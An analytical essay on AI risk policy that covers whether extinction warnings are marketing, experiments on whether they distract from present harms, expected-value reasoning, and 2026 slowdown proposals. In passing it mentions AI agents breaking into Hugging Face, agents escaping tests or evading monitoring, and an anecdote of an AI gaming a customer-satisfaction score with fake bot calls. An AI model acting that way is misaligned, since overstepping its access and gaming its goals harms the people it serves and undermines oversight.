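The results so far are mixed. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Yet Anthropic recently delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, and OpenAI has twice halted some of its work. The companies gave something up by doing this, though not much compared with stopping. A greedy company would refuse to stop alone, but so would a frightened one that expected less careful rivals to take the lead.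 The refusal is therefore not evidence for one motive over the other.

### Who warns and who denies

Marketing can explain why AI companies repeat the warning, but the warning didn't start with them. I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

Some people have also given up their jobs to warn about AI. Hinton left Google, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. Anthony Ha, another TechCrunch editor, thought the resignation set Coxon apart from executives who talk about the danger and keep building AI.

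On 18 November, the day before the listing, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff. The Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, also signed, and urged investors to consider whether the returns were worth risking the lives of people they love.

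Some people who believe the warnings about self-improvement are trying to spoil the largest share sale in history, which they would not do if the warnings were only an advertisement for AI companies. However, the statement is not a petition about extinction, and its signatories share a low opinion of Anthropic. They include Steven Pinker, who has long made light of doomsday scenarios, and Guillaume Verdon, who is best known for wanting AI to develop faster.

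These people all have interests of their own. Charities that warn about AI need donors, and professors like attention. But their income doesn't depend on AI looking valuable, so the commercial explanation accounts for their warnings much less well.

Other people profit from denying the danger. Richard Socher runs Recursive, the startup that Clune co-founded to build self-improving AI, which investors have valued at $4.65 billion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself*, reports three reasons that Socher gave in December for thinking the fear overblown:

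1. Self-improving AI would still need chips and other supplies, and Recursive's staff decide what its systems are rewarded for.
2. A company that spent billions on a badly misaligned AI would turn it off, because customers wouldn't want it.
3. A pause that everyone joined would be "self-serving" for the companies in front, because it would keep them there.

Socher's own story weakens his first reason. If an AI is told to raise a company's customer satisfaction score, he said, the quickest way is to build a million bots that phone in with top ratings. When the AI in his story was told that the ratings had to come from real customers, it gave away a $1,000 gift certificate on every call. People had set the goal both times and still didn't get what they wanted. Lichtenberg notes that Socher's second reason assumes the company can turn the AI off. The third is a reasonable point about fairness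 between companies, but it doesn't address whether the technology is dangerous.

Recursive's valuation also shows that investors will pay billions for the promise of self-improvement without any talk of apocalypse. The need for money therefore doesn't explain why Anthropic presents this capability as frightening rather than harmless. A reputation for caution may help it win customers and staff, as the statement's signatories suspect, and its founders may also believe what they say.

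Nvidia also has an interest in fast AI development, because it sells the chips developers use and has invested in Recursive. In September, after Amodei had repeated his call for a slowdown, Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, advised developers to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Anyone who dismisses Amodei because he profits should dismiss Huang and Socher for the same reason.

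### What a motive can show

An example shows how far that dismissal should go. Suppose a reader thinks some danger has a 10% chance of being real, and that a company would announce it 90% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it weren't. Hearing the announcement should raise the reader's estimate to 25%. If the reader then learns that the company profits from such announcements and would make one 90% of the time either way, the announcement is no longer evidence of the danger, and the estimate should return to 10%.

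It should not fall below 10%, because a motive cancels only the speaker's testimony and leaves all the other evidence as it was.

This matters more the more a piece of evidence rests on someone's word. Anthropic's staff say AI has made them about 12 times as fast, and a sceptic can reasonably give that very little weight. The trend in benchmark scores is easier for outsiders to check. METR's conclusions fall in between, because much of the evidence behind them is redacted. Sacks questioned METR's independence in September.

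Readers hardly have to take OpenAI's word for the break-in at Hugging Face, because Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. Sean O'Kane, also of TechCrunch, thought such incidents looked less like packaged publicity than like companies that didn't fully understand what their models were doing.

Self-interest can also give a company reason to understate its AI's effects. In August, Anthropic's public account of how much AI was speeding up its research sounded more modest than its confidential one. A company that only wanted to look powerful would have overstated the speedup, but a higher figure could have crossed the threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy, so the company had a reason to give a lower one.

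### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

A sincere and accurate warning could still do harm if it made people forget those AI is already hurting. Ha takes the companies' trouble controlling their models seriously, but also worries that talk of extinction draws attention away from lost jobs and data centres' energy use.

The best test of this worry so far is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in the journal PNAS. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total:

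- **Study 1** (February): 3,000 Americans.
- **Study 2** (May): 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
- **Study 3** (June): 4,800 Americans.

The researchers assigned people to one of four groups. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. The headlines came from real articles, and the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times so that the writing style would be the same for every group.

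Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In Study 1, the researchers asked whether AI was capable of causing each outcome. They realised that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so in Study 2 they asked about the two separately. In Study 3, they asked all three questions.

The table gives the change in average ratings among people who read the existential headlines. The adjusted *P* value is roughly the probability of a change at least that large occurring by luck if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses. The researchers had preregistered 69 hypotheses (written them down before collecting the data), and without the correction, three or four would normally pass the usual 5% test by luck.

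| What people rated | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
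| Likelihood of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about existential risk made people think AI somewhat more capable of catastrophe. Six of the seven ratings of immediate harms also rose, though only one rise is clearly more than chance. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, those ratings should have fallen.

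The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly misses significance at the 5% level. It suggests that after reading about extinction, people may have thought that bias or false information would matter less. The fall did not recur in Study 3, which was larger. A simple average of the two results is a small fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. Still, the paper's title makes a stronger claim than its results support. Hoes and Gilardi describe the results more carefully as no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

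People in every group of Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if one outcome is a global catastrophe and suggests that people use these scales loosely.

The experiments also measured only the immediate effect of reading five headlines. Years of such headlines might have a larger effect, or people might get used to them. Participants can say they are very worried about every danger, but grant money, job openings and legislative time are limited. Critics who complain of distraction are often talking about these resources, which the experiments did not measure.

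### Grants, searches and summits

The main evidence on those resources is an analysis that Grunewald published in late 2023, after the pause letter and the extinction statement had brought existential risk into the news. Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about existential risk than to their critics. He looked for signs that attention to near-term harms had fallen, and mostly found none.

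President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Critics such as Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. One analysis of Google searches found that when searches about existential risk rose, searches about AI and copyright tended to fall, but searches about the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, tended to rise. For most of the other topics, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The analysis assumes that nothing unmeasured drove both kinds of search, which its author admits isn't realistic.

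Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is the best evidence on the other side. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that global dangers needed a global meeting, while countries could deal with bias and misinformation through existing channels. That division is reasonable if those channels work, but people harmed by biased software still had to raise their concerns elsewhere.

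Grunewald also collected grants from two foundations that support work on near-term harms. Because the grants run for different lengths of time, they are easier to compare per year:

| Funder and recipient | Grant made in 2021, per year | Grant made in 2023, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation to the Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 | $443,000 |
| Ford Foundation to DAIR, Gebru's research institute | $333,000 | $550,000 |
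| MacArthur Foundation to AI for the People | $100,000 | $175,000 |

All three grew, but the MacArthur Foundation had also given DAIR $500,000 a year for two years from 2021, and Grunewald lists no later grant to replace it. If there was none, DAIR's income from the two foundations fell by about a third. The list is too short to show a trend in either direction, and foundations can take many months to change their priorities.

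It also covers only one of the two kinds of work. Showing that safety research took money from work on near-term harms would require several years of totals for both from the same funders. Even those totals might not be enough, because interest in all AI topics grew after ChatGPT came out. Grants for work on near-term harms could have risen and still be smaller than they would have been without competition from safety research.

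Funding for research on AI's harms and risks is tiny beside commercial investment in AI. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, which is about 0.25 per cent of what Anthropic raised in its listing. A government that wanted more research on both present harms and uncontrollable AI could fund it with a very small levy on AI companies, without taking money from either.

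### The distraction argument, step by step

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the complaint into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
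3. It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. For each effect, the philosophers ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. These are the right questions, even though Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer.

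They accept that investment has soared, but think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They add that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates by playing down risks, so executives evidently don't need to warn of an apocalypse to influence policy. On the third effect, they found little evidence that companies consistently steered discussion towards the future. In 2024, for example, whistleblowers filed a complaint that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from telling regulators about safety risks.

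Events in 2026 have made part of this out of date. The heads of the leading companies now often talk publicly about future risks, so the third effect is much more plausible. The second has become harder to describe. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, but two months later Amodei was asking for binding law. The critics' claim that executives use distant dangers to avoid regulation fits the accord better than it fits Amodei's request.

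Swoboda and colleagues also dispute the second premise, arguing that attention isn't always fixed and that concern about one danger can spread to others. The rise in Hoes and Gilardi's Study 1 is a small example. But they concede that trade-offs exist. For instance, someone concerned mainly with loss of control might think a developer is wasting effort by removing prejudice from a model's training data. Their conclusion that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported" is fair for the period they studied, but it doesn't rule out distraction.

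### What legislators have done with their time

American lawmakers have done more about near-term harms than about catastrophic risk. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. In 2025, Congress passed the Take It Down Act on intimate images. By early December 2026, eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws on the subject.

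Counting the laws that pass is an incomplete measure of distraction, because legislators can spend months on bills that fail. They are now spending more time on catastrophic risk. In November, California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. A revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, added a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). Such bills were rarer in 2023 and 2024, so evidence from those years can't show what the new ones will displace.

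Voters may limit how much the warnings displace attention from current harms. Tangermann notes that lawmakers who campaigned against data centres are about to take control of Congress, and they owe their seats partly to complaints about what AI is doing now. Comparing committee hearings before and after September 2026 would test the distraction hypothesis better than another survey. If hearings on fraud and discrimination become rarer in 2027 while hearings on self-improvement become more common, the critics will have evidence they now lack.

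## How to weigh the two kinds of concern

A legislature has limited time. To divide it well between fraud and self-improving AI, it has to compare harm that investigators have documented with a catastrophe that may never happen. The standard tool for such comparisons is expected value, which multiplies how bad an outcome would be by how likely it is.

### Expected value and its two unknowns

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI has a 1% chance of causing an event that kills 800 million people, about a tenth of everyone alive. The expected number of deaths is 1% of 800 million, or 8 million. A safety programme that cuts the chance by a hundredth, from 1% to 0.99%, saves 80,000 lives in expectation. If the chance started at 0.01%, the same proportional cut would save 800 lives in expectation.

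As a formula:

expected lives saved = *p* × *r* × *N*

Here *p* is the probability of the event, *r* is the share of that probability the programme removes, and *N* is the number of people the event would kill. With *N* at 800 million:

| Chance of the event (*p*) | Expected deaths | Lives saved if *r* is a hundredth | Lives saved if *r* is a ten-thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 million | 800,000 | 8,000 |
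| 1% | 8 million | 80,000 | 800 |
| 0.01% | 80,000 | 800 | 8 |

Suppose the same money would certainly save 1,000 lives if spent on reducing a harm AI already causes. The safety programme would then be the better choice in three of the six cases and worse in the other three.

Nobody has measured *p* or *r*. Well-known people's estimates of *p* run from under 0.01% to over 99%, a wider range than the table covers. People argue much less about *r*, though it matters just as much. Forecasters can estimate how many months a law would delay some AI milestone. But to estimate how much that delay would lower the chance of disaster, they would have to know what people would do with the time.

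*r* can even be negative. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he helped found Anthropic on the theory that a careful company near the front of the field could raise everyone's standards. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If the acceleration adds more risk than the better standards remove, the strategy does harm, and it does more harm the more dangerous AI is.

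The figure of 1,000 lives saved for certain is also partly invented. Nobody knows how many people die because of what a chatbot told them, so nobody knows how many a better safeguard would save. But researchers could find out within a few years, which they can't do for an event that has never happened. Many present harms also don't belong in a count of deaths. Someone would have to decide how many unfair job rejections weigh as much as one death, and calculating expected value doesn't help with that.

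### Invented probabilities and present victims

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) repeats Bostrom's argument that existential risks are worth working on even if none is very probable, because the loss would be so large that even the smallest reduction in risk has a very high expected value.

But this reasoning can justify almost anything. Suppose someone counts 10 million billion possible future people as well as those alive now. A project with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them all is then worth 10 million lives, and hardly any programme against present harms could match that. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks Pascal out of his wallet by promising an absurdly large reward.

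The philosopher Huw Price, who co-wrote the 2023 reply to *Nature*, responds to this objection in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He calls it reasonable but not relevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. He is right about *p*, and the example of 800 million deaths gives large numbers without counting anyone in the future. But his answer doesn't cover *r*. A grant to one research group might reduce the risk by a hundredth, a billionth or nothing, and an advocate who is free to choose the figure can again get any result. One sensible check is to divide the advocate's figure by a hundred and see whether the grant still looks worthwhile.

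Another objection is that victims have a claim to compensation even when the money would do more good elsewhere, whereas in an expected value calculation, compensation is just one more way to spend the money. When Dutch officials wrongly demanded money from families, the government owed those families compensation, even if the same money could have saved more people from malaria.

This is a good objection, but it applies to catastrophic risk as well. A reckless driver wrongs the people on the pavement even if the car misses them. If a company knowingly exposes everyone to a 1% chance of death, those people are alive now and can object without adding anything up. So thinking in terms of claims doesn't put present harms first. It draws attention to who is causing each harm or danger, and that party can often be made to pay. Victims of biased software and people at risk from a future system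 would then not have to compete for the same public money.

### Price's low bar

Price's reply to *Nature* uses a rule he sums up as "big bang, low bar": the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. This rule can be applied with less precise numbers than an expected value calculation needs. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on emergency rooms, where doctors accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so much worse. Criminal courts do the reverse, letting some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake.

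Under this rule, experts who dismiss the danger from AI have to consider how likely they are to be wrong. Suppose an expert is 99% sure of an argument that catastrophe is impossible, but would put the risk at 10% if the argument failed. The expert's overall estimate should be 0.1%, which is 10,000 times the very crude ceiling that Price takes from aviation accident rates.

Price answers the complaint that such probabilities have no data behind them with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that seals in the booster rockets might fail in cold weather, and managers overruled them. NASA's management told investigators that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. Neither number came from large trials, but someone still had to decide whether to launch.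 Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers' rough estimate was close.

The comparison is imperfect, as Price partly accepts. The engineers who gave the warning worked for the company that designed and supplied the seals, but nobody has built a superintelligence.

The rule also works better for research than for regulation. Finding out whether AI agents hide from investigators costs little and could narrow the range of reasonable estimates of *p*. Shutting down an industry is very expensive, and a government can't decide when to do it just by setting a low bar for taking a danger seriously.

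### How present harms could raise the risk of catastrophe

Some present harms might make a catastrophe more likely, in which case reducing them would serve both concerns. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, something that may not threaten humanity's future by itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens people's ability to respond. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could push countries to use nuclear weapons or develop biological ones.

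Existing AI could act as a risk factor. Social media companies use AI to choose posts that hold people's attention, which favours anger and false information. Convincing fakes also make it easier to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. In a pandemic, people who distrust their government may refuse vaccines or ignore a quarantine.

AI could also strengthen states and companies in dangerous ways. Face-recognition surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely, and Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes a tyranny that the world can't recover from. Large technology companies are already hard to regulate. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country.

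The last route is an arms race. States or companies that fear falling behind have a reason to cut corners on safety, and if they are still doing so when they build much more capable AI, they may lose control of it. This route has gained the most support since 2022. AI company staff who signed the July 2026 letter wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

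Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate how much any of these routes adds to the total risk, and they mostly leave out the ways in which AI could reduce it. Their argument also doesn't cover many present harms. A biased hiring tool or bad advice about epilepsy drugs has no obvious route to human extinction, so a government that cared about present harms only as risk factors would neglect the people hurt by them.

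Weak enforcement may be a more general link between the two kinds of concern. For example, state auditors found apparent violations of New York City's hiring-software rules, most of which city officials had missed. A government that struggles to check hiring software is unlikely to inspect an AI company's unreleased models well. Learning to check hiring software properly would give it staff and experience it could use to inspect those models.

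### The case for one field of AI safety

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that a single field should study both kinds of harm. It defines AI safety research as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This definition covers bias, surveillance and economic harm as well as terrorism and uncontrollable agents.

The two philosophers think many safety researchers would agree with this definition if asked. In practice, researchers often treat the field as being about catastrophes from future systems. A field's boundaries affect who works together, how it sets priorities, and which experts politicians consult.

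Much of the technical work already applies to both kinds of concern. Researchers who study how a model processes information internally can look for signs that it is being deceptive or treating applicants differently because of their race. Both problems can be hard to detect from the model's answers alone.

But a shared field would still have to divide its money. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge each project on its merits, and for work on catastrophic risk that means estimating *p* and *r* again. A broad definition of AI safety might also let a company present a better filter for offensive language as safety progress while doing nothing about loss of control. Companies could prevent that confusion by reporting separately what they spend on each problem.

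### Policies that serve both concerns

Requiring companies to report serious failures to a regulator would help with both kinds of concern. Public databases now depend largely on what journalists notice. With mandatory reporting, the regulator would learn about dangerous conversations with chatbots as well as agents that escape from tests. The requirement might also have led someone to investigate the early warning signs at OpenAI before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

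Outside testing is another such policy. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposed mandatory testing modeled on the American aviation regulator. The same testers could check whether a model gives dangerous medical advice and whether it tries to evade monitoring. The details still matter, because testers have limited time and a law may cover only some companies. According to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei's November plan applies only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small company that sells software for ranking job applicants would be exempt.

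Liability gives companies a financial reason to prevent harm, and it works best when a court can identify the victim and the cause. It can't work the same way for a catastrophe. At a million dollars per life, 800 million deaths would cost 800 trillion dollars, about 600 times what Anthropic was worth on its first day of trading. No company could pay that, so the threat of liability gives it little extra reason to be careful. Liability can still help indirectly if companies have to pay for smaller failures, such as a break-in by their AI agents, that resemble the early stages of a catastrophe.

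Other decisions force a choice between the two kinds of concern. Halting the training of new models doesn't help people whom existing models have hurt, and rules on hiring software don't contain agents. Skilled people are also scarce. Parekh reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. Each of them can work on detecting hidden agents or on what a chatbot should tell a suicidal teenager, but not both at once.

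### Resilience or delay

Another choice is between making society better able to withstand AI's failures and slowing AI down. Supporters of the normal technology view generally prefer resilience. Its great advantage is that most of the money is well spent even if the danger from AI turns out to be small, because well-protected networks and tested backups also help against human criminals. But resilience depends on people being able to recover from a failure and learn from it, which they might not be able to do if they couldn't shut the system down.

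Slowing AI down would be most valuable if the risk is large, because it gives people time to solve the problem first. If the risk is small, the delay mostly postpones AI's benefits. Three proposals from 2026 would slow AI down, each more than the last.

#### The July letter

In their letter, staff at AI companies ask the American government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They don't ask anyone to slow down now. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. By one count on the day of its release, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed.

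Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the companies want outside help. Each might prefer that everyone slowed down, but one that did so alone would fall behind. They would need a way to check that their rivals had slowed down too. The government already had a cruder power in export controls, which forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, according to Fortune (2026). But stopping one company's models doesn't slow the whole field.

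If the risk is small, the letter's proposal would still take some research and diplomacy, and governments might later misuse the tools. If the risk is real and nobody has prepared, governments would have to invent inspections and negotiate a treaty in the middle of a crisis. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the letter, said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but that failing to plan for one would be negligent. This is a good argument even for someone who thinks the risk is quite low, because preparing requires giving up much less than slowing down.

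Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter was much too soft. He said that if experts disagreed this widely about whether a bridge was safe, it would be closed immediately. His comparison is fair about the size of the risk, but unlike a city closing a bridge, anyone who stops developing AI has to worry that rivals will continue.

#### Amodei's November plan

Amodei's plan would become binding law for the most advanced developers. It has five parts:

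1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
4. Companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
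5. The government can block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The waiting period addresses self-improvement most directly. A runaway loop requires each round of improvement to take less time than the last, and a fixed wait sets a minimum time for each round. But the wait applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many small improvements.

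The forecaster Eli Lifland has estimated how much time the wait would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, assumes that it starts in January 2027 and, generously, that it covers every small improvement:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait, required by law | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
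| 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying voluntarily | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are medians from very wide ranges. In the same model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run gains only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

Whether a delay of a few months is worthwhile again depends on *p* and *r*. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would prevent a million deaths a year through better medicine. A four-month delay would then result in about 330,000 more deaths. If the chance of the 800-million-death event is 1%, the delay is worthwhile if it removes at least a little over 4% of that risk. If the chance is 0.01%, the delay would result in more deaths than it could prevent, even if it removed the risk completely. The delay might cause fewer deaths than this example assumes, because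 hospitals and drug companies could use each new model during the wait.

Lifland supports the wait but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, not months. The mathematician Olle Häggström is more critical of Anthropic's 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first proposal to slowing to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. The fog illustrates not knowing *p* well, but the analogy omits a drawback of stopping, which is that other developers are also moving ahead.

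Amodei rejects a pause partly for that reason. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. A pause that binds every American company would leave their relative positions roughly unchanged but shorten their lead over China, which Parekh says is rarely more than six to twelve months.

People can support such rules without trusting Amodei, who proposed them. After his first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that society should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. But Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and thinks regulation can change which uses of a technology make money.

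#### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes banning superintelligence, pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and seeking agreements with other countries. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that some employees of leading AI companies back the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

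The bill's definition of superintelligence is much broader than the usual one. It includes any system that matches human performance across many tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the sponsors themselves describe AI already in use as having the traits the bill would ban. The objection has force because models now do a wide range of professional work, and a judge might well find that some meet the definition.

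If the risk is small, the ban would do by far the most harm of the three proposals. In the illustration, where the ban loses a million lives a year, completely removing a 1% risk would save 8 million lives in expectation, and the ban would lose that many in eight years. At a 10% risk, it would take 80 years. But if the risk is real and immediate, a few months' delay may be far too little, and only the ban would stop American companies from building the dangerous system.

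An American ban might not stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. Lifland's group would have the United States pause AI research first, to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and kept racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. The Sanders and Casar ban would stay in force whatever China did, unless Congress repealed it.
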